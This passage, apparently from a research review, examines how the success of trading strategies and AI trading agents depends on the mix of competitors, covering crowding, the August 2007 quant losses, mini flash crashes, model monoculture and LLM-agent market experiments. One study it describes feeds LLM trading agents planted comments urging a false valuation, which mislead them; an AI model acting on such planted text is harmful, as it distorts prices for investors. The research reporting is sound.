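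In real markets, the best candidate for such a cycle is the rotation between value investing and growth investing, which favours fast-growing companies. Each style has outperformed the other for long periods over the last 30 years. Vie and colleagues note that this resembles population cycles and ask whether the interaction of the two styles could produce it. Interest rates could also explain the rotation, since growing companies borrow to expand and benefit when borrowing is cheap. Thirty years also covers only a few cycles this slow, and returns alone do not show whether one style's capital peaks after the other's, as a predator's population peaks after its prey's.

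### Contests between trading algorithms

Computer scientists found the same dependence while trying to find the best trading algorithm. Their contests simulate a continuous double auction, the format of most large exchanges, in which anyone may post a price or accept one at any moment. Each software trader has a private limit, the highest price at which it may buy or the lowest at which it may sell. Its score, called efficiency, is its profit as a percentage of the maximum expected.

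Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which Vytelingum introduced in a 2006 doctoral thesis, was recognised as the best trading algorithm for over a decade. AA estimates the price at which supply and demand balance and how widely trades scatter around it, then uses both estimates to set its own prices. Vytelingum reported that it beat the main competing algorithms by small margins over about 25,000 simulated market sessions. In 2011 De Luca and Cliff added human opponents and again found AA ahead.

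The first published doubts about AA's dominance came from a 2015 master's thesis by Vach, according to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019). Vach varied how many traders used each algorithm. When one trader in six used ZIP, a simple learning algorithm, and the rest used AA, ZIP scored 99.5% and AA 88.5%. Vach then tried every way of dividing six places among AA, ZIP and GDX, an IBM algorithm that estimates how likely an order is to succeed at each price. Of the 25 mixes with more than one algorithm, GDX won 14, AA 10 and ZIP one.

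Cliff then ran 3.4 million sessions. AA was competitive in the traditional set-up, where all traders receive their orders at once and the balancing price rarely moves. It did badly when orders arrived continuously and the balancing price followed movements taken from real markets. Overall, it did worse than ZIP and even Shaver, a rule that does little more than improve on the best current price by one cent.

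Snashall and Cliff returned to the traditional set-up and ran more than a million further sessions, covering every ratio of four algorithms. With ZIP among the four, AA averaged 99.7% and GDX 98.9%. Replacing ZIP with traders that quote random prices within their limits reversed the order, with AA averaging 95.1% and GDX 95.8%, though neither algorithm had changed.

Those gaps are under one percentage point, and the significance tests cover only a second set of markets, with more complicated price movements. GDX was significantly better in 16 of the 18 comparisons there. Snashall and Cliff conclude that GDX "routinely and reliably dominates AA". However, their averages give every ratio equal weight, and the ratios don't occur equally often in a real market, so GDX's advantage also depends on which ratios are common.

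A strategy's returns also depend on speed. GDX took about 78 microseconds to choose a price and AA about 6, but the simulator gave every trader as much time as it needed. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) reports that the ranking changes in a simulation that runs the traders in parallel.

The ranking is even less stable when algorithms learn, because their opponents can change their behaviour while the proportions stay the same. *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races* (2021) compares such traders to cheetahs and antelopes, where faster cheetahs may lead to antelopes that turn more sharply. It also raises the question of whether the traders could collectively settle into stable behaviour that is worse than the alternatives.

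### Traders in real markets

Few researchers have studied these relationships among real traders, because exchanges rarely reveal who traded with whom. A partial exception is Finland, where a central register records what each Finnish investor bought and sold every day.

Between 1995 and 2009, many of the investors who traded Nokia shares fell into groups whose members bought or sold on the same days more often than chance would explain. Only about a fifth of the groups with more than five members had a recognisable successor the next year. But one line of successive groups, in which government bodies were over-represented, lasted twelve years. Its members held many different stocks and seldom traded. In another line, where households and non-financial companies were over-represented, investors held fewer stocks and did a larger share of their trading on days when companies announced earnings.

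*Ecology of trading strategies in a forex market* (Sueshige, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) followed all 1,015 traders on a large dollar-yen trading platform for one week in June 2016, with every order timed to the millisecond. It sorted the frequent traders by how their orders responded to recent price movements. Some tracked trends over about half a minute and others over several minutes. A few traded against the trend, including the two who traded most often.

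Eighty traders, 8% of the total, shared one combination of styles and placed over 40% of orders. Traders who mostly accepted other people's prices tended to have better Sharpe ratios than those who mostly posted prices for others to accept (a rank correlation of 0.54). Very fast and very slow traders both did well. The fast ones made small profits at low risk, and the slow ones made larger profits by taking more risk, which looks like two niches in the same market.

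The ecological matrix of Sueshige and colleagues records how many traders used each combination of styles and how they fared. Unlike an interaction matrix, it does not measure what happened to one group when another grew, and data from a single calm week could hardly show that. The Finnish records cover enough time for the mix to change, but the analysis grouped traders by shared trading days, which common news could also produce, and did not compare the groups' profits. Both sets of records support the idea that distinct strategies coexist, but the evidence that returns depend on the mix still comes mainly from simulations and algorithm contests.

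### Testing AI agents in more than one mix

Trading strategies are usually tested with a backtest, which replays past prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. This assumes that the strategy's own trades would not have affected the market. *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead put 20 types of trader into one simulated market. Some followed fixed rules, some used neural networks trained to forecast prices or to trade, and some ran on a large language model. Types that did better than average gained a larger share of the population, while random switching kept the others from disappearing.

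The traders' population shares became more even after a burst of good news, and the language-model traders took over after bad news. Two forecasting networks finished ahead in a simulated day that used real news from July 2025. Which traders won matters little, because Zou and colleagues chose the equation that converts success into population share, and all their language-model traders ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The comparisons also changed the news and the mix of traders at the same time.

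The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison because AI agents with the same instructions had shorter trips on average when people took a quarter of the places. Neither average is the agents' true ability. A developer who tests an agent only among copies of itself learns how it performs when it makes up the whole population, and one who tests a single copy among older agents learns how it performs when it is rare. These tests don't show how the agent ranks against its rivals when it holds, say, a third of the places.

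Snashall and Cliff tried every mix, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of types grows. Sixteen agents of four types can form 969 mixes, and sixteen agents of ten types can form over two million. A tester can still vary the tested agent's share of the population from rare to common, and swap some of the other types, to see whether the ranking holds. If the ranking reverses, the useful result is the share at which that happens.

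Even when strategies are tested against the right mix of competitors, their ranking may not last, because the results can change which strategies traders use. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of trading agents built on language models, points out that a successful strategy attracts imitators, who may make it unprofitable.

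## Crowding when many traders use the same strategy

People use the word "crowding" for two ways that imitators can hurt a strategy. As traders put more money into the strategy, each one's trades use up part of the profit available to the others, so returns fall gradually. There is also a risk of sudden loss, because when many of these traders hold the same shares, a hurried sale by one lowers the value of the others' holdings and may push them to sell too.

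### How a price pattern shrinks as traders share it

Farmer works out the first effect for a single predictable price rise. Suppose a share will on average rise by 1% tomorrow, and one trader notices. The trader buys today and sells tomorrow. By the impact rule, buying c dollars' worth raises today's price by c/λ, and selling lowers tomorrow's price by the same proportion. If nobody else reacts to the changed prices, the trader makes

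profit = c × (π − c/λ)

where π is the size of the pattern, here 1%, and λ is the liquidity, again $100 million. Trading $0.5 million leaves a return of 0.5% and a profit of $2,500, which is the most the trader can make. At $1 million the profit is zero.

In the first case, the trader moves half of tomorrow's rise to today. In the second, the whole rise moves to today. A single trader who understands market impact stops at $0.5 million, the strategy's carrying capacity, and so does not make the market efficient.

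Several traders get closer. Suppose N traders know about the pattern and each tries to maximise its own profit. If C is the total they all trade, trader i makes cᵢ × (π − C/λ). One more dollar from trader i earns π − C/λ, but it also costs cᵢ/λ, because it lowers the return on every dollar that trader i is already trading. The trader stops when the two are equal:

π − C/λ = cᵢ/λ

Everyone faces the same condition, so everyone trades the same amount c, and C = Nc. Solving gives c = λπ/(N+1). Together the traders remove N/(N+1) of the pattern and leave 1/(N+1) of it. (Farmer's preprint prints 1/N, but that would mean a lone trader leaves the pattern untouched, and it conflicts with his own formula for c.)

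| Traders | Each trades | Pattern left | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0.50% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $333,000 | 0.33% | $1,111 | $2,222 |
| 4 | $200,000 | 0.20% | $400 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $100,000 | 0.10% | $100 | $900 |
| 99 | $10,000 | 0.01% | $1 | $99 |

The total shrinks because each trader considers only how its trading lowers its own return. Nine traders who agreed to trade $0.5 million between them would make $278 each instead of $100. But one of them could then raise its trade from $56,000 to $278,000 and make about $770, while the other eight dropped to about $154 each. Farmer compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

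Other traders do react to prices. If trend followers see today's rise and buy tomorrow, they support the price just as the trader is selling. Suppose each 1% rise today brings in enough buying to add 0.2% tomorrow. A lone trader's best trade then grows to $625,000 and its profit to $3,125. Value investors have the opposite effect because they sell after a rise. In both cases, tomorrow's part of the pattern still falls by exactly half, but the part that moves to today is larger when trend followers dominate. Farmer concludes that patterns created by trend followers are harder to remove.

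Farmer argues that trend followers reduce each other's profits, since traders with the same rule buy at prices they have all pushed up and sell at prices they have all pushed down. He says it is a common mistake to think they benefit from each other's buying because it strengthens the trend.

### How one exit turns into many

The pattern-sharing calculation assumes that everyone sells on schedule. Suppose instead that ten funds each hold $2 million of the same company's shares, and one of them needs cash and sells its whole holding. With liquidity of $100 million, the price falls by about 2%, and each of the other nine loses $40,000 although nothing has changed at the company. A fund that borrowed three-quarters of the purchase price has lost 8% of its own money. If its worried lender demands repayment, it has to sell too, and the price falls by roughly another 2%. If all ten sell, the price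 ends up about 18% lower.

Something like this seems to have happened in August 2007. Hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered some of the worst losses in their history, and the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable firms had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to any fund's trading records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they tried to explain the losses by simulating a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells borrowed shares that did better, in equal dollar amounts. It makes money when the previous day's moves reverse, and the balance between the two sides should protect it from market-wide swings.

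| August 2007 | Unleveraged return | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

Leverage of 8:1 means $8 of positions, long and short combined, for each dollar of the fund's own capital, which is four times the level in the unleveraged column. Even without the extra leverage, the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the variation in the strategy's daily returns in 2006.

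Leverage connects the two kinds of crowding. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Over the same period, the assets of the hedge funds most likely to use such strategies grew to more than $160 billion. The strategy would have needed leverage of about 9:1 in 2007 to match the return it earned in 1998 with leverage of 2:1. Falling returns therefore probably encouraged the borrowing that made a rush to sell so damaging. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline in returns partly to crowding, but also to better trading technology and less volatile share prices. They calculated the leverage from the simulated returns and did not observe how much real funds had borrowed.

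Some evidence suggests a sell-off of similar holdings. The main share indexes rose slightly on the 7th and 8th, so neither bad news nor a general fall can explain the first losses. The simulated strategy did worst in some groups of medium-sized companies. Funds of this kind tend to favour such companies, because small ones are hard to trade in bulk and large ones offered little profit. The timing also fits, because funds usually take several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, and July had brought heavy losses on mortgage investments. A firm that owned both mortgages and shares might have sold the shares because they were easier to sell.

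Friday's rebound suggests that the earlier losses did not reflect new information about the companies, since prices should then have stayed where they were. Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large portfolios were sold off quickly on the 7th and 8th, which led other funds to cut their positions on the 8th and 9th. Selling was a prudent way for each fund to limit its own losses, but the combined sales caused further losses. A fund that sold on Thursday also missed at least part of the recovery, while one that could keep its positions all week came close to breaking even.

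The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another, because they studied the same historical data with similar statistical methods, and many used risk models from the same few vendors. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and bets against those with even ones. The strategy has no merit, but if one large fund using it closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money. The August losses are therefore little evidence of whether the funds' models were any good.

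By comparison, the simulated strategy hardly reacted in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and many bond funds had to sell. Khandani and Lo suggest that less money followed such strategies at the time, funds borrowed less, and fewer firms held both bonds and shares.

Khandani and Lo stress that all of this evidence is indirect. It comes from one simple simulation, public prices and a database that funds join voluntarily. They can't tell whether lenders forced the first sales or several managers chose to reduce their risk without realising how crowded the strategy was. Their follow-up of the same name, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used transaction data to trace the selling back through July. It also added a second cause, a temporary withdrawal of market-making money that began on 8 August. If so, some of the loss came from a lack of buyers.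 The rebound doesn't show how much, because prices would also have recovered when the buyers came back.

Crowding is harder to identify when the whole market is falling, as a recent episode shows. HedgeCo's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports figures from Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and can see their trades. In the week to 15 October 2026, funds that pick shares by studying companies lost money every day. Hedge funds had been net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI-related shares for five sessions in a row, mostly by closing positions rather than placing new bets against the shares.

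On 15 October 2026, stock pickers, computer-driven funds and funds that mix strategies all fell by more than 0.8%. According to Goldman, that happened on three days in 2026, but on none between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. This suggests that funds with different methods held much the same shares. But South Korea's main share index also fell by over 7% that day, and Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) lists geopolitical shocks and turbulent credit markets among the causes of the month's losses. Crowding probably made the losses worse, though these figures can't show by how much.

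### Price spikes too fast for people

The losses of 2007 took days, but Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for crowding on a much shorter timescale in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, or at least a dozen per trading day. The definition came from Nanex, a data firm whose founder co-wrote the paper.

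When these events last longer than about a second, their sizes fit a power law, a pattern of many small moves and a few huge ones that is common in financial data. The power law stopped fitting when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues took the change as a sign that, on these shorter timescales, people no longer take part and machines trade only with each other.

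They explain the spikes with a model in which too many machines share too few strategies. N agents watch the last m price moves, each recorded only as up or down. Each agent has a few strategies for responding to what it sees. It uses whichever has done best recently, and stays out if none has done well enough. The model contains 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, so what matters is the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N

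When η is above 1, there are more strategies than agents, so few agents share a strategy and their orders mostly cancel. The typical price move then grows with the square root of N, like the difference between the numbers of heads and tails when N people each toss a coin. When η is below 1, many agents happen to use the same strategies and place the same orders, so the typical move grows in proportion to N.

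Suppose 1,000 agents have two strategies each. If they remember twelve price moves, they have 8,192 strategies to draw on, and the formulas give a typical imbalance of about 30 orders. With a memory of only three moves, they have 16 strategies, and the imbalance rises to between about 140 and 200 orders. Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast algorithms have to be simple and have little memory, which puts them in the crowded case.

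In the model, adding agents that do the opposite of the most popular strategies should reduce the swings about tenfold, while adding agents with random strategies reduces them by a factor of at most about 1.4.

The spikes may not be the work of many machines. One large order that uses up a series of standing offers at worse and worse prices leaves the same record as a crowd of small orders, ten or more price changes in a row. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months and attributed 68% to intermarket sweep orders. US rules allow these orders to run through the offers on one exchange even when another has better prices further down its list, because the sender has to match only the best displayed price elsewhere. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds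 over 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

Because upward spikes were about as common as crashes, Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a faulty rule was to blame. That is a good argument against a rule that affects only falling prices, but not against sweep orders, which can buy as well as sell.

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. A person could have sent such an order, so the speed of an event doesn't prove that machines were reacting to one another. But the data recorded times only to the nearest second, and in the remaining 40% or so of events, no single order moved the price that much.

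How far an order moves the price depends on the standing offers it meets. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 of these events in 2008 and Apple shares had nine, and Braun and colleagues noticed that Goldman's list of standing offers had many gaps while Apple's was densely filled. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, followed this up with more precise data on 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events hit American Airlines on one day, when traders who had bet against shares rushed to buy them back. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, and the biggest jumps came after relatively little trading. In their explanation, traders cancel standing offers, which briefly thins the market, and an ordinary order then moves the price a long way.

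This leaves some room for crowding. If many algorithms cancel their offers on the same signal, market makers leave the market at the same time, much as Khandani and Lo suspect they did in 2007. But people cancel offers too, and the price records don't show who did. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that data on who traded might be needed to choose between explanations. Their model shows how a shortage of strategies could cause sudden jumps, but there is only weak support for it as an explanation of these particular jumps, and single orders in a thin market explain many of them more simply.

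### When AI agents crowd each other

Returns fall with crowding only if the agents share a limited reward, as AI agents do when they bid for the same customers. If each agent decides how much work to offer, and every extra offer lowers the going price, Farmer's calculation applies almost unchanged. It has the same form as Antoine Cournot's nineteenth-century model of competing producers, in which N identical firms reduce the profit margin to 1/(N+1) of the largest any customer would accept. If agents instead undercut each other's prices for a single job, two bidders may be enough to eliminate the margin.

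Profit also depends on who sets the total amount traded. A company that runs nine identical trading agents would make $900 from the pattern in Farmer's example if it told each agent to maximise its own profit, and $2,500 if it capped their combined trades at $0.5 million.

Agents that solve separate tasks don't crowd each other in this way. If a thousand agents each repair a different company's software, the thousandth can do as well as the first, even if they all use the same method. They could still make the same mistakes if they run on the same AI model, but that is a different problem. They may also compete for an input, such as time on a busy server, and the crowding then depends on the supply of server time, not on the number of tasks.

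Crowding can cause a rush to sell only if traders hold an asset that loses value when others sell it. When a bidder stops bidding for a group of customers, the remaining bidders benefit, whereas the funds that sold in 2007 hurt the funds that remained. A closer parallel would be agents that buy computing time in advance and can resell it. If one agent had to sell quickly, the others' holdings would lose value, and any agents that had bought on credit might have to sell too.

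## What happens when many AI agents run on the same model

Crowding occurs when a trading strategy does well and attracts money, until traders who once used different methods hold the same shares. AI agents can be alike from the start, without anyone first finding a profitable strategy, because many of them depend on the same few underlying models. This dependence is called model monoculture. For example, if a million people ask the same chatbot whether to sell, one trained model produces all the answers.

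Crowding also limits itself to some extent, because traders leave a strategy when its returns fall. This limit is much weaker for a shared model, because people choose a chatbot for its price or general usefulness. Few will switch to another chatbot just because too many other customers got the same advice about shares.

When the shared model is wrong, the agents' errors add up instead of cancelling out. In Johnson and colleagues' model of price spikes, the orders of machines that shared a strategy added up in the same way.

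### How much AI agents trade on their own

In April 2026 the Bank of England told British lawmakers that it was simulating the risks of AI to the financial system and would test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told other central bankers to be ready for more surprises from the technology (*Agents of change*, 2026). She thought existing rules might not be enough, since a person probably can't approve every action an agent takes (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Reuters). She also warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis.

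But Breeden herself says in Seers that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) points out that commercial trading systems often rely on specially trained models rather than a general language model with a prompt. In October 2025, a public trial cited in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each, far too little to move a price, to trade in real markets.

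AI advice may affect markets sooner than trading by AI agents does. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% of whom used AI tools for investment decisions. An investor who follows a chatbot's advice is trading on the model's output even if she places the order herself, so if many investors consult the same model, its advice could move prices without any agent making a trade.

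### How alike different models trade

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent price movement, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. For each model, they worked out how much of its trading the gap explained and set that part aside, because buying an underpriced share pushes the price towards its value. They then compared the remaining trading for each of the 21 pairs of models.

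The leftover trades were more strongly correlated between models that scored higher on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The correlation limits how much anyone can gain by spreading decisions over more models. If N models each have leftover trades with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of their average is

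(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. Averaging ten models therefore gives a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent models. Averaging a thousand models would only reduce it to about 0.010.

The finding about companies is weak because the paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those include only three pairs from the same company. The leftover trades may not be mistakes, since two competent traders should respond to momentum and analysts' opinions in similar ways. A model that answers erratically can't correlate closely with anything, so some of the rise in correlation with ability may come from better models making fewer random errors.

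Ross and colleagues also put language models into simulated markets with traders who bought and sold at random. Each market used one of three models, two from the Claude family and one Gemini. As language-model agents replaced random traders, the price followed the share's true value more closely. The Gemini model, the least capable of the three on a general knowledge test, did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

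The agents did badly when they all received the same false information. In each round, they read eight comments which all said that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, agents running on any of the three models always traded in the right direction.

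This shows that shared misinformation can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but not how much of the harm came from sharing a model. No market mixed the models, and a mixed group reading the same eight comments might have made the same mistake.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Kohli, an independent researcher, used the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured to estimate how many separate opinions millions of AI-advised investors hold between them. In the calculation, a fraction h of the variation in agents' views of a share comes from their clients' personal circumstances, and the rest comes from the model. A fraction ρ of the model's part is common to all AI providers, and the remainder is specific to one provider.

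Two clients of the same provider then have views with a correlation of 1 − h. For clients of different providers, the correlation is only (1 − h)ρ. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, which is also a standard measure of market concentration. The average correlation over all pairs is (1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H), and with very many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

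1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

In September 2026 one chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli takes ρ as 0.48 and h as 0.4. The denominator is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.494, and the effective number is 2.0. With perfect provider diversity, H would be close to zero, the denominator would fall to 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.288, and the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

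The last column below repeats the calculation with twice as much personal variation.

| Providers | H | Effective number, h = 0.4 | Effective number, h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single provider | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Consumer chatbots, 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Business customers, 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Perfect diversity | 0 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

How much advice varies between clients matters more than how many companies supply it. It is also the least certain input, because Kohli assumes the value of 0.4 and gives no measurement to support it, so the figure of 2.0 is best read as "a few". Still, the figure would be large only if advice were very personal, and under any of these assumptions it levels off as the number of clients grows.

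### Why shared risk rules cause more selling than shared models

Kohli tested whether a market with two effective opinions crashes more often than one with ten, using a simulation where AI agents manage portfolios of 20 shares. The simulation uses American share returns from 1990 to 2022, and the agents are formulas that reproduce the measured correlations between language models. Each agent generates views about the shares and runs an automatic risk check every day. Half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve their holdings once a client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

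The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Replacing today's concentrated providers with ten equal ones barely changed the fall (+0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%).

The agents' views were mostly about which shares to prefer, so they sold one share to buy another and the market as a whole hardly moved. When volatility rose, their risk rules made many of them reduce their holdings of every share at the same time. The resulting falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by traditional automated advisers with the same views but with monthly reviews at staggered times. For market-wide selling, an agent's risk rule therefore seems a better guide to its "species" than the model it runs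 on.

Concentration did matter when a single model went wrong. Kohli made the agents of one provider too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false signal, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers.

This also shows a weakness in the main result. Views caused little market-wide selling because they were mostly about which shares to prefer. If real language models tend to produce pessimistic views about shares in general, at different times for different providers, concentration would matter much more.

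Kohli then compared ways to reduce the falls, with the agents managing 5% of the market:

| Measure | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | about 0% |
| More personal advice (h of 0.8) | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting the agents' trading on days of heavy flow | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% |
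| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Noise made things worse because agents kept reversing their trades, which increased turnover about elevenfold. The best remedy depended on the risk rule. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, since all agents see the same volatility, while slower trading worked better for rules that respond to losses.

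In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. The combined measures reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points. In a replay of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final trough was slightly shallower.

Kohli also proposes a fragility index, which a supervisor could calculate without seeing any client's trades. It combines the market's volatility, the size of the swings in the agents' total buying and selling, and the effect of trades on prices. Kohli generated 240 simulated economies with different settings and used the first half of each to predict the falls in the second half. In the 80 economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in these falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none. The full index includes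 a term for how strongly selling feeds on itself, but leaving it out made no difference. The index assumes the same link between trades and prices that generates the simulated data, an advantage it may not have in a real market.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, offer weak evidence from real investors that shared models are dangerous. They combined a model of correlated AI trading with 99.5 million holdings that American fund managers reported between 2013 and 2024, and estimated that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. But they infer the spread of AI partly from how funds' holdings have converged, which can happen for other reasons, such as the growth of index investing. Most of the period also came before language-model agents existed. Their model is also puzzling, because each trade moves the price less as AI spreads. That normally means the market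 is getting deeper, but Meng and Chen describe it as getting less deep.

### Bank runs among identical agents

A group of agents can also fail when the safest choice for each depends on what the others do. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw should withdraw first, even from a bank that would survive if they all stayed. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in three such situations. The same model filled every role in a run, and each model had five runs per situation.

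| Situation | Who decides | What they choose | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors over 12 rounds | Stay or withdraw | 77% |
| Debt rollover | 8 lenders over 7 rounds | Extend the loan or demand repayment | 83% |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers over 9 rounds, with 14 pledges needed | Pledge, wait or take back a pledge | 23% |

The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models. Crowdfunding failed less often because a hesitant backer does no lasting damage. Each early withdrawal from the bank, however, forces it to sell assets cheaply and leaves less for the depositors who stay.

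Some of this fragility comes from the design. Fu and colleagues chose settings where success was possible but failure was a real danger, so the percentages are weak evidence about actual banks. Each agent also stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew the decision at random. If every depositor gives only a 5% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds, the chance that a given depositor never withdraws is 0.95¹², or 54%, so nearly half would leave. A direct choice between staying and withdrawing might have produced far fewer bank runs.

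Fu and colleagues then let agents make binding promises to stay. When depositors could form their own coalition, bank failures fell from 77% to 26%. Paid promises attracted only about half as much early participation as unpaid ones. In the debt situation, unpaid agreements that the borrower organised worked best. All of these remedies changed only how the agents dealt with one another, not the models they ran on. Because no group mixed different models, we can't tell from the experiment whether agents in such a group would have needed these promises.

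### Price bubbles in single-model and mixed markets

Saxena and colleagues did compare single-model markets with a mixed one. They repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment, replacing its human participants with six agents who forecast a share's price over 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the share is worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true.

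When all six agents ran on the same model, four of the 15 language models tested produced a bubble in every run, with the price staying above 300 for at least three periods. Ten models never did, and the remaining one, Qwen3-32B, did in 40% of runs. In the original experiment with humans, five of the six groups produced a bubble.

The mixed market had six different models. In single-model markets, two of them always produced bubbles and four never did. Bubbles appeared in 26 of the mixed market's 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. Mixing models made the market harder to predict but not reliably stable. This was only one mixture. In another, where five of the six agents ran on the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B, every run had a bubble.

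Agents also behaved differently in different company. Those running on GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash forecast a price at or very near 60 when surrounded by copies of themselves, but began to follow the trend when the other five ran on Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini made the bubbles form more slowly. Gemini-3-Flash made them sharper, and earned 536 points per period against 388 for the agents around it. Testing either model only among its own copies would have missed this. (Both models could identify the 2008 experiment when asked, but neither knew how high its bubbles had gone.)

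Ouyang and Sui used a more realistic market, an auction in which agents could buy and sell shares for 20 periods. They told every agent in its instructions that a share was worth exactly 14. Twenty copies of DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14. With twenty copies of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the typical error was more than 10, although the newer Llama 3.3 priced the share almost perfectly. In markets split between two models, pairing a model with a steadier one often reduced the mispricing, but some pairs mispriced the share as badly as the worse model did alone.

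A sentence or two in every agent's instructions could also change market prices. The average price was about 17 with the standard instructions, 22 when the instructions encouraged agents to chase price trends, and 15 when they discouraged it. (The paper's text calls these figures scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1, so the figures look like prices.) Most of the other habits that Ouyang and Sui tried to encourage had little effect.

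Copies of one model can therefore keep a market stable or badly destabilize it, depending on the model. Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the two versions of Llama show how quickly a ranking can go out of date. The repeatability of single-model markets is more useful to a tester than the ranking, provided that the deployed agents will mostly interact with copies of themselves.

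### Whether identical agents find separate niches

In nature, competition can push similar species towards different foods. If competition also led identical AI agents to specialize, a monoculture might break up on its own. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) reports that competition alone is enough to cause such specialization.

Li's eight identical learners are simple statistical programs that choose among five forecasting methods, using data on cryptocurrency, commodities, weather, sunshine, traffic and air quality. Each dataset has several "regimes", such as rising and falling markets, and different methods suit different regimes. In each of 500 rounds, the learner with the best result wins, and only the winner updates its estimates of how well the methods work. The winner's recorded affinity for the current regime also rises.

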